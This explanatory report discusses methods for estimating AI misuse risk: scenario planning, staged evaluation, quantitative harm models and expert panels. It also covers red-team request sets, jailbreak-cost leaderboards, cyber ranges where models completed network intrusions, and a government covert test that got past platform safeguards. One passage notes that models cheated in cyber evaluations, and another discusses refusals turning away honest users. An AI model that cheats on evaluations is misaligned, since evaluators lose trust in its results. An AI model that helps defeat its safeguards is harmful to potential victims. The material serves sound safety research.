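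Terrorism has a similar imbalance. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional threats about as much importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to hire terrorism experts. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. A pre-mortem of the first major attack is poorly suited to finding such gradual harm, because there may be no single event to work backwards from.

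There is a good argument for paying special attention to catastrophic harms, because a society can learn from its first hundred cases of fraud but may not get a second chance after a pandemic. Still, it is a mistake to put catastrophes and everyday harms on the same list. A panel could keep a separate list for each, so that it compares stalking with fraud rather than with biological weapons when deciding what needs attention.

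### Keeping score and starting again

Forecasters improve mainly by finding out when they were wrong, which requires predictions with a date and a probability. One common scoring method squares the difference between the probability and what happened, so lower scores are better. A panel that gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over dozens of predictions, the scores show whether a panel regularly exaggerates. Scoring works much better for common misuses such as fraud, which produce results every year, than for catastrophes. A panel with a good record on fraud may still be poor at judging biological weapons.

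Planning scenarios need revision because their starting point goes out of date. The Government Office for Science published its 2023 scenarios only in April 2025, when the year in which it had set their turning points had already begun. In June 2026 it replaced the stories entirely with *AI Scenarios 2030*, which has six uncertainties instead of five because labour displacement now has its own heading. Malicious use has moved from the heading about how people use AI to the one about security, which also covers the problem of keeping AI systems under control.

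The lowest score for capability now stands for AI that is substantially better than the systems of 2026. In Slow Burn, the closest counterpart to AI Disappoints, progress slows and businesses let AI do little by itself, but AI still writes nearly all code. Misuse is most widespread in the Open Frontier scenario, where progress also slows but downloadable models nearly catch up with the best closed ones, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders. In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI is more capable but defences stop most large-scale threats. The voice fraud would probably be easier in Open Frontier, despite its less capable AI, because the fraudsters could download what they need and would face weaker defences.

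The office gives no likelihoods for these futures because, it argues, scenarios are meant for deep uncertainty, when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and more data would not resolve it. It does suggest that officials ask what they would have to measure to know which future they were moving towards. For the voice fraud, they could track how many free cloning tools are available and how often the police find a cloned voice in a fraud case. A sharp rise in either would be a reason to revise the scenarios early.

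Revising a set of scenarios can also remove a misuse from consideration. The Department of Health and Social Care treated highly capable AI as a certainty when it adapted the 2026 scenarios to its own work, so it kept the three futures with the more capable systems and dropped the other two, including Open Frontier. This was reasonable for planning how hospitals will use AI, but a hospital that also used those three to plan its defences would miss the future in which criminals can most easily download what they need to attack it.

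## How likely is a misuse, and how much harm would it do?

A ranking of possible crimes doesn't show how likely each one is or how much harm it would do. One way to estimate both is to gather evidence in stages, starting with whether an AI system can do the harmful task at all and ending with whether anyone uses it that way. Another is to multiply estimates of how many people will try, how often they will succeed and how much harm each success will do.

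Goldstein and Sastry (2024) developed the staged approach in *The PPOu Framework*. PPOu stands for plausibility, performance and observed use. Evaluators apply the framework to one system and one malicious use at a time, so they first need a list of malicious uses.

### Can the system do it at all?

At the plausibility stage, a red team tries to make the system carry out the malicious use just once. The testers identify the skills the use requires and decide what would count as success. They then try to produce a success by rewording their requests, giving the system extra tools or training it further on the harmful task. They can also have another AI system generate many test inputs.

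A model may pose a risk if it has a capability close to a dangerous one. For example, a model that can design new harmless chemicals could plausibly design a dangerous one, even if nobody has asked it for one. Goldstein and Sastry suggest allowing a safety margin, because further training can noticeably improve a finished model.

This stage reduces uncertainty about what is feasible, and a developer can complete it before release. But a failed test doesn't prove that the system is incapable. Goldstein and Sastry cite an experiment in which a model did better when the request began with "Take a deep breath". A red team that never tried anything similar might have reported that the model couldn't do the task.

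A successful attempt is also easy to overrate. If an expert gets only one usable answer in a thousand tries, a criminal has little reason to use the system.

### Is it better than what misusers already have?

The performance stage measures how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does the harmful task, compared with the alternatives. The cheapest method is a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks with known answers. Benchmarks make it easy to compare systems, but the answers may have been in a model's training data, and a high score doesn't show that the model can do the harmful task in practice.

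Experiments come closer to real conditions. In one that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent letters, some written by people and some by AI, to 7,132 US state legislators. The legislators answered the AI letters only slightly less often, so someone could plausibly use AI to fake constituents' opinions. Researchers can also model costs, for instance by calculating how much a propagandist would save if a certain share of a model's output were usable.

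The comparison with other tools matters most. In an exercise published in June 2023, students at MIT got chatbots to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and explain how to make them. Policymakers and journalists took notice, and people read the exercise as evidence of uplift. But it didn't compare the chatbots with a search engine, so it was only evidence that misuse was plausible. Later studies that made a comparison gave a less clear picture of the danger.

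Performance tests reduce uncertainty about whether a misuser would gain anything from the system. They can't fully reproduce the conditions of a real crime, partly for ethical reasons. For example, it would be wrong to give a new model to a state propaganda agency as an experiment. Real misusers may also have a version without safeguards, or face defences that the experiment left out.

### Does anyone use it that way?

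At the last stage, investigators look for actual misuse and record who used the system, for what and how often. A provider can monitor its own customers, but if people run a downloaded model, investigators have to rely on journalists, criminal forums, leaked messages and incident databases.

The results can show that the original scenario was wrong. In an example from Goldstein and Sastry, testers worry that terrorists will ask a model for new chemical weapons, but the terrorists use it to plan the timing and logistics of an ordinary attack. Similarly, US government analysts in the 1980s feared that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat instead came from criminals who used encryption to hide what they were doing, so the analysts had been wrong about both who would misuse it and how.

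Observed use is direct evidence of what people do, but it's incomplete because misusers try not to be seen. The ones who get caught may be less careful than the rest, and collecting more cases of the same kind can make the bias worse. A lack of cases is also hard to interpret. Patrols may be missing uncrewed drug boats, for example. The record for one system also doesn't show what people will do with a better one.

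Goldstein and Sastry expect evaluators to move back and forth between the stages, since an unexpected misuse gives the red team something new to test. Their framework mainly concerns people who use AI and leaves aside systems that act by themselves, an omission that matters more now than it did in 2024.

A misuse can pass all three stages and still do little harm. Ten fraudsters and ten thousand fraudsters both count as observed use.

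### Multiplying four estimates

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the size of the harm with a short formula:

**expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success**

Suppose the fraudsters with the cloned voice start targeting companies instead of grandparents. They phone an employee, pretend to be the director and ask for an urgent transfer of $200,000. All the figures in this table are invented.

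| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 50 | 60 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 10 | 15 | × 1.5 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 | × 1 |
| Expected annual harm | $2 million | $5.4 million | × 2.7 |

No single change is large, but together they raise the expected number of successful frauds from 10 to 27 a year, nearly tripling the harm.

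The formula counts gangs and attempts separately because AI can change each number for a different reason. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that AI may attract new criminals as well as let existing ones work faster.

The extra $3.4 million is the harm added by AI as a whole, not the marginal risk of one company's voice service.

### The world without AI

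To calculate how much harm AI adds, Murray and colleagues first estimated a baseline, the harm that attackers would do without significant help from AI. They built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and took the baseline figures from police, government agencies, security companies and news reports. Most of the data were two or three years old, from before attackers widely used AI.

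The data are poor because victims often don't disclose attacks and attackers rarely publicise their failures. A cybersecurity expert therefore reviewed each baseline. To test this process, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer and made up reasons to support them. The reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and spotting three planted errors doesn't show that the other nine figures were right.

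The baseline will also become harder to update. Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that as criminals come to use AI routinely, there will be fewer attacks without it to measure.

### Dividing an attack into steps

The probability of success is the most complicated of the four factors, so Murray and colleagues split it into steps using the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of cyberattack techniques. An attacker has to succeed at every included step, so the probabilities multiply.

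The voice fraud might have three steps. The gang reaches an employee who can make payments (50%), convinces that employee (20%), and gets the money out before the bank stops it (20%). Multiplying these gives the 2% in the table. If a cloned voice raises the chance of convincing the employee to 30%, the overall chance becomes 3%. Even a voice that fooled everyone would raise it only to 10%, because the gang would still have to reach the employee and get the money out in time.

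Anterola, Ball and colleagues note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that difficult physical steps may limit a chatbot's effect on biological weapons in the same way.

Splitting an attack into steps makes each question easier to answer and shows where a defence would help most, but it can leave out routes that an attacker might take. Suppose there are two independent ways to complete a step, each with a 20% chance of working. An attacker who can try both has a 36% chance, so a model that includes only one understates the danger. An expert who judges the step as a whole might have allowed for both without listing them.

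### From test scores to crime

No data directly link a model's test score to the number of successful crimes, so Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate the relationship. They used the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

The experts imagined that a particular task was the hardest one an AI model could reliably solve. They then estimated, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to complete a given step. Repeating the question for five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve relating test scores to risk. The same research group had tried this earlier on a single step, developing and deploying malware, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025).

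A curve like this lets someone estimate the risk from a new model without consulting the experts again. But the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the benchmark measures the skills the misuse requires. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which is central to phishing and would be central to the voice fraud.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. When Murray and colleagues made their calculations in October 2025, they put the best score on Cybench at 55%, and a model that could solve everything on it was still hypothetical. By July 2026, the best score was about 93%, according to Anterola and colleagues. The benchmark could no longer distinguish one leading model from another.

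### Nine people and five personas

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts first made estimates separately, then discussed them online and revised them. This is a form of the Delphi method, which lets people learn from each other without having to agree. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range.

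The panel considered only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, in which the attacker locks the victim's data until the victim pays. That scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight, the researchers wrote descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as each of them. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

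The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each factor from the range that an expert considered plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Each round uses only one expert's estimates, so one expert's pessimistic estimates are never combined with another's optimistic ones. The result is a spread of possible values for the annual harm, which shows both what the experts think most likely and how uncertain they are.

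### Higher risk in seven scenarios out of nine

With the best AI of late 2025, estimated harm exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate for phishing by amateurs increased the most. No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor.

The estimated harm fell for espionage by top state agencies and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts said this was because current AI tools would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. That may be true, but part of the fall looks like an artefact of the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. This removed some of the very high values and so lowered the average.

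Seven out of nine is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers chose scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the nine are not a fair sample of cybercrime. For eight of the nine, the estimates of what AI adds came from a language model.

Human and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was more than ten times that of the simulated experts.

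The human experts also disagreed with one another, especially about quantities, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert's estimate for a world with AI was only a third of the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Experts whose guesses were far from the group's average should have been less confident, but only some were.

Murray and colleagues "do not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making". They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to deal with first. Their estimates are probably too high because they assume that attackers can get around every safeguard on the AI and that defenders don't improve their defences in response.

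### Do criminals want the tool?

A hacking benchmark is a poor basis for estimating how many people will turn to crime. A gang may avoid a capable tool because it distrusts the provider, its current methods already work, or its leader doesn't like using computers.

CREST, a British research centre on security threats, argues that evaluators should add intelligence about how malicious actors operate, including their preferences, their readiness to adopt new technology and how their groups work. Its argument draws on research published in July 2024 by CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's centre for security and emerging technology. By CREST's figures, 85.6% of evaluations look at what models can do, 5.3% at how people interact with them, and 9.1% at their effects on wider systems.

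The voice fraud example shows how much adoption can matter. In the table, all 60 gangs use AI. If the ten newcomers use it but only 20 of the original 50 gangs do, while the other 30 continue without it, the expected harm is $3.9 million instead of $5.4 million, even though the technology is the same.

CREST makes a reasonable case that preferences matter as much as capability, but doesn't measure how much they matter. Reluctance to use a tool may not last. If a few gangs start making more money with cloned voices, the others will have a good reason to copy them. An evaluator could treat low adoption as a reason to expect less harm this year, but it's a poor reason to expect less harm in five years.

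### When an input is doubtful

The $5.4 million estimate depends on four guesses. The table shows how the estimate changes if one guess is wrong and the other three are right.

| Doubtful input | Value in the example | Plausible range | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 3% | 1% to 6% | $1.8 million to $10.8 million |
| Number of gangs | 60 | 30 to 150 | $2.7 million to $13.5 million |

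If the chance of success is 1%, the gangs do less harm with AI than the $2 million they did without it. The chance might be that low if a gang used AI to make many more calls but prepared each one less carefully. Doubt about a single input can therefore leave it unclear whether AI increases the harm.

If each of the four inputs could be anywhere from half to double its stated value, the harm could be anywhere from about $340,000 to $86 million. But errors in different inputs will often cancel out. If each input has a 90% chance of being between half and double its stated value, and the errors are unrelated, there is about a 90% chance that the harm is between $1.35 million and $21.6 million.

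But the errors may well be related. Someone who overestimates how good cloned voices are will probably also overestimate the number of new gangs, the number of calls and the chance of success. The true range is then closer to the wider one. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume the inputs are independent. Checking that assumption soon becomes laborious, since five inputs form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

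### The dispute over numbers

Even numbers this uncertain are useful because, as Murray and colleagues point out, they let people who disagree find out exactly where. Suppose one expert puts the annual harm from voice fraud at $5.4 million and another at $1.8 million. They may discover that they agree on the number of gangs, the number of calls and the amount of money involved, and differ only on how often employees believe the caller, which researchers could test. If the two experts had called the risk "high" and "moderate", they might never have found out what they disagreed about.

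People can also check estimates against events. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures hardly change, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

Some of the criticism of these methods comes from people who use them. Malcolm Murray, who led the work on the nine cyber scenarios, is also an author of *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which reports on a workshop with 22 experts. Some participants doubted that complicated models were justified when there was so little data. Jackson and colleagues warn that added detail may give "a false sense of accuracy", because the results can depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions.

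These models are also hard to check. Insurers can compare a model of flood damage with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes that people most want to estimate haven't happened. Using language models as experts adds circularity, because AI is then helping to estimate how dangerous AI is. Human experts aren't very reliable either. Goldstein and Sastry cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers. In most of the papers, fewer than half of the forecasts came true.

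A risk model's estimate can be too low as well as too precise. The model covers only the scenarios that somebody chose to include, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current estimates are lower bounds. This matters more when declaring a system safe than when comparing two defences.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts directly how likely different levels of harm were over five years, for 24 types of AI risk, including misuse. The experts didn't have to agree on a chain of steps, and they could consider harm to rights and democracy as well as financial loss. But a single overall judgement doesn't show which part of a scenario an expert doubts.

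Jackson and colleagues also describe an alternative that maps how several causes, including defences, together determine whether a risk crosses a threshold. This approach can account for defenders better than a single chain of attack can. But the number of estimates it needs can grow very quickly, since an outcome that depends on ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024 combinations.

### An estimate from July 2026

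Anterola and colleagues used a version of the method to compare the danger thresholds that AI companies set for themselves. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime.

They make clear that nearly everything used to calculate that figure is uncertain. It assumes a baseline of $500 billion a year, but the baseline could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figure changes in proportion, so it could be anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion. They chose many of the other inputs for illustration. The figure also leaves out any benefit of AI to defenders. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from common attacks such as phishing, the total would drop to $30.7 billion.

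The estimate stays far above $1 billion through all of these changes. The researchers took that figure from a California law on catastrophic AI risk. The comparison is loose, because the law counts the damage from a single incident and the estimate adds up a year of mostly small attacks. Still, the argument that public access adds more than $1 billion a year holds whether the true figure is $30 billion or $68 billion.

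A second conclusion, about whether restricting the model to vetted customers would be enough, is much less secure. To bring the added harm below $1 billion, the restrictions would have to cut misusers' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be if the model were public. Nobody has published the measurements needed to tell whether they would. The researchers considered the evidence too thin to give any figure for biological weapons.

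How accurate the estimates need to be therefore depends on the decision. Suppose a bank can pay for one of two measures against voice fraud. Making companies call the director back would halve the chance of success, and closing suspicious phone accounts would cut the number of attempts by a fifth. The call-back rule prevents more harm whether there are 60 gangs or 600, so the bank can choose between the measures without knowing how many there are. But if the rule costs $10 million a year, the bank needs a rough idea of the number of gangs to decide whether the rule is worth the money, because it would prevent $2.7 million of fraud a year with 60 gangs and $27 million with 600.

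## How is a misuse scenario tested?

A misuse scenario connects a misuser to a harm through a series of tasks. Testers can't ethically run the whole series because it ends in the harm itself, so they measure one or two steps at a time and reason about the rest. To test the scenario of fraudsters who copy a grandchild's voice, testers could choose among four kinds of test, listed here from least to most realistic.

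| Kind of test | What testers would do | Link it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Set of harmful requests | Submit 1,000 recordings made without consent and count how many the service accepts | Getting past the service's checks |
| Simulated target | Have the cloned voice talk to an actor who plays a grandparent | Holding a conversation in that voice |
| Trial with and without AI | Compare callers who have the cloned voice with callers who don't | Persuading someone to pay |
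| Covert test of the public product | Open an ordinary account and prepare the fraud without telling the company | Preparing the fraud with every safeguard switched on |

More realistic tests usually cost more. NIST suggests starting with cheap automated tests, which may be enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the results are unclear or worrying, it suggests running more precise tests.

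### Sets of harmful requests

In the simplest test, testers send a model a list of requests it should refuse, and a person or another model judges whether each reply gives real help. The share of harmful replies measures how easily a misuser can get an answer, but not whether the answer would work.

The security company Gray Swan publishes misuse test results for 54 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It tries to get each model to help with chemical or biological weapons and reports the chance that the model's safeguards break within one attempt. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released the same month, it was 5.7% and 6.2%. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of models' training data.

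A misuser who keeps trying can have a good chance of success even if the success rate per attempt is low. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 5.7% would give a misuser an even chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, and a rate of 1.4% would do so in about 50. Real attempts aren't independent, since a request that fails once will often fail again, and the provider may close the account long before the fiftieth attempt.

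Testers can also measure how much it costs to break a model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get a model to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two of the four models in the July test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood the attacks. Breaking either of the others, Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost less than $300, which almost any gang that defrauds companies could afford. A price is easier to use in a scenario than a percentage because the scenario already describes the misuser's budget.

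### The cost of refusing honest people

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on these tests but be useless. This matters particularly in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need the same tools. For example, a company's security staff and a thief can both use a port scanner to find the open entrances to a network.

In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe how their company, Scale AI, grades these tests. Graders first score how harmful the user's request is without seeing the model's reply, because a dangerous answer might make an innocent question look malicious. They then score the reply by what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who receives an explanation of ransomware still has to write the program and find a victim, while one who receives a working program only has to find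 a victim.

The two scores together determine how serious the finding is. If a model provides a working scanner, the finding is medium severity when the user wanted to check their own code and critical when the user named a target. A model also fails if it refuses a legitimate request.

In September 2026, the company sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models. An open-weight model did worst, replying harmfully to 44% of them. Every leading closed model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

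Oathout and colleagues call their score for the reply "capability uplift", but it is a grader's estimate, because nobody tried to use the replies. Each of the 1,849 prompts was a single message, and a language model judged the replies. The company, Scale, recommends more demanding tests in which the model works as an agent that writes and runs code, and experts then judge what it built. Scale sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in showing that testing is necessary.

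The effect of refusals depends on who is asking. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with computer security, of whom 980 are honest and 20 are criminals. If the model refuses 90% of the criminals and 5% of the honest people, it turns away 18 criminals and 49 honest people. The criminals can then try an open model, which may well answer. A test that counts only harmful replies would show that the model stopped 18 of the 20 criminals, but not that it also refused 49 honest people.

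Models also struggle in biology to refuse hazardous tasks while still completing routine ones. xAI reports that its Grok 4.6 was the only model in a comparison to score above 50%, a low bar, on both refusing disguised hazardous tasks and completing routine biological work. The tasks came from the company LatchBio.

### A simulated company network

Advice that looks dangerous may fail when somebody tries to use it. For computer attacks, testers can check this safely by building a cyber range, a simulated network that an AI agent tries to break into. This test measures whether the agent can complete a long series of steps and recover from mistakes.

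The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has had to keep building harder simulated networks for models to attack. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results of testing three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far. The range has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months on the range with the security company SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed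 the design.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

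Twelve successes in 12 runs are unlikely to be due to chance. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of doing as well. The test conditions are a better reason for caution. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

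The missing security team matters a great deal in scenarios that depend on avoiding detection. Gekker and colleagues, for example, count a model as dangerous if it can carry out an attack that standard security software would probably not detect. A range can show that a model can move from one computer to the next, but if setting off alarms has no consequences, the model doesn't need to avoid them. The AI Security Institute listed the lack of active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for alerts as limitations of its earlier ranges. In a real company, 15 hours might be long enough for someone to notice the intruder and disconnect the machine.

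The models worked without human help, so the result is relevant to misusers with no hacking skills as well as to experts. An unskilled misuser would still have to choose a victim, get the model to cooperate and make money from the break-in.

Some testers use real software and hardware instead of a simulated company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding and exploiting weaknesses in real products. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the human difficulty labels don't reliably predict how hard a challenge is for a model.

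The score also depends on how long testers let the model work. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, raising the limit on computing power changes the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve. A low limit can therefore make a model look safer than it is. The institute has also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is if testers count a cheat as a success.

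### Novices in a laboratory

A range test can be run without human participants, but many misuses require people to carry them out. In an uplift trial, researchers give AI to some participants, chosen at random, and not to others, then compare what they achieve. Random assignment should make the two groups otherwise alike, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They were divided into two groups. Both could use the internet, and one group, of 77 people, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the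 safety filters off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The participants attempted five tasks that together simulate the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus.

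Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success by 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The trial's design assumed much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

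Among participants with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but fell slightly behind at the end of the DNA task.

Hong and colleagues later combined the data from all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely gives a modest benefit. A tripling looks improbable, at least with those models and users.

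Several things may have limited the benefit. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

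The trial measured only hands-on skill. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into a complete project. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since more capable models and more practised users could do better.

Other trials measure an earlier step, the work a misuser can do at a computer. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy to answer questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience to do longer coding tasks. Skill at such tasks may help someone plan an experiment, but it doesn't give them the laboratory skills to carry it out, such as keeping cells alive.

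Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that models have rapidly reached the top of every publicly described biology benchmark, including those meant to capture practical laboratory skills. But it is unclear what the scores mean for biological weapons, because the benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work hard. In 2025, novices struggled in the laboratory even with help from models that already outperformed experts on some benchmarks.

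### Covert tests of public products

In all but the simplest of these tests, the testers removed the safeguards or used a version of the model unavailable to the public. In a covert test, they use the ordinary product without the company knowing, so they face the same filters, monitoring and account checks as a real misuser.

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested misuse scenarios on Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most used AI platforms. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes two scenarios, which the office chose after talking to experts: an attack meant to kill many people and an attack on infrastructure meant to cause economic damage. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and identified them only by letters, so readers can't tell which company's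 product did what.

GAO needed less than 12 hours on each of the four platforms to get detailed information that could help someone plan an attack. All four platforms at some point refused, removed information or suspended an account, but GAO got past these safeguards every time with commonly known techniques. Company officials generally responded that they would keep improving the safety of their platforms.

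GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were viable, and consulted experts about which parts it could safely check. Some parts presumably remained unchecked, and nobody carried out an attack. The result therefore covers planning and the safeguards meant to block it, but not obtaining materials, building anything or avoiding the police.

The tests, like the MIT exercise on pandemic pathogens, don't show how much of the information the user could have found with a search engine. They establish what Goldstein and Sastry call plausibility, but not what they call performance.

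GAO also had experts to tell it which information was sound. A misuser without experts may be unable to distinguish a workable plan from a flawed one, just as the novices couldn't always recognise a wrong DNA sequence. GAO therefore partly measured the combined ability of the platform and its testers.

GAO's four successes out of four are compatible with the failure rates below 1% that Scale found for the two best models, because the tests differed. Scale counted replies to single messages about hacking, while GAO's testers could keep trying for hours, on a different subject and with earlier versions of the products. A model can refuse more than 99% of individual requests and still comply when somebody keeps trying. The GAO result is more relevant to a scenario with one determined misuser, but Scale's figures are better for comparing models because every model received the same prompts.

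### Capability and safeguards need separate tests

When a model fails to help with a harmful task, it may be unable to help, or its safeguards may have prevented it. A misuser would gain nothing by stealing a model that lacks the ability, but can look for a way around safeguards if they are the only obstacle.

Testers can distinguish a model's capability from the strength of its safeguards by testing it twice. They first turn the safeguards off and try to get the best performance they can. They then turn the safeguards on and see whether a red team can still access the capability. NIST also suggests testing the product built around the model, since an application can add or remove safeguards.

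Often only one of these results is available. The table shows what can be concluded from it.

| Known result | What follows while the other is unknown |
|---|---|
| The model can't do the task | Safeguards hardly matter for this misuse until a stronger model appears, provided the testers tried hard enough |
| The model can do the task | A thief, or anyone who defeats the safeguards, could use the capability, but it is unclear how many people could defeat them |
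| The safeguards hold | Ordinary users get little help for now, but it is unclear what would happen if someone stole the model or the safeguards weakened |
| The safeguards break | Misusers can get answers, but the answers may be useless |

Zero Energy tests capability with the safeguards off. Its result should not be dismissed for that reason, but it does not show that anyone with an OpenAI account can break into a company. Gray Swan's rates of 1.4% and 2.9% for the same model do not show whether the safeguards would prevent this, because they concern chemical and biological weapons. A safeguard result is useful only with a capability result for the same misuse.

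The trial by Hong and colleagues also measured capability, in the form of uplift. The filters were off, so good safeguards cannot explain the small difference it found. GAO tested capability and safeguards together. Its testers got through, which shows that the platforms had some capability and that their safeguards were not enough. If the testers had failed, GAO would not have known whether the platforms lacked the capability or the safeguards had worked.

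For a model with open weights, only the capability result remains valid, because anyone can train the refusals out. The capability of a closed model also gives an early warning of what open models may later be able to do. In 2026, the AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persisted, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. The institute cautioned that its finding did not predict whether open models would reproduce the larger jumps that closed models had made since.

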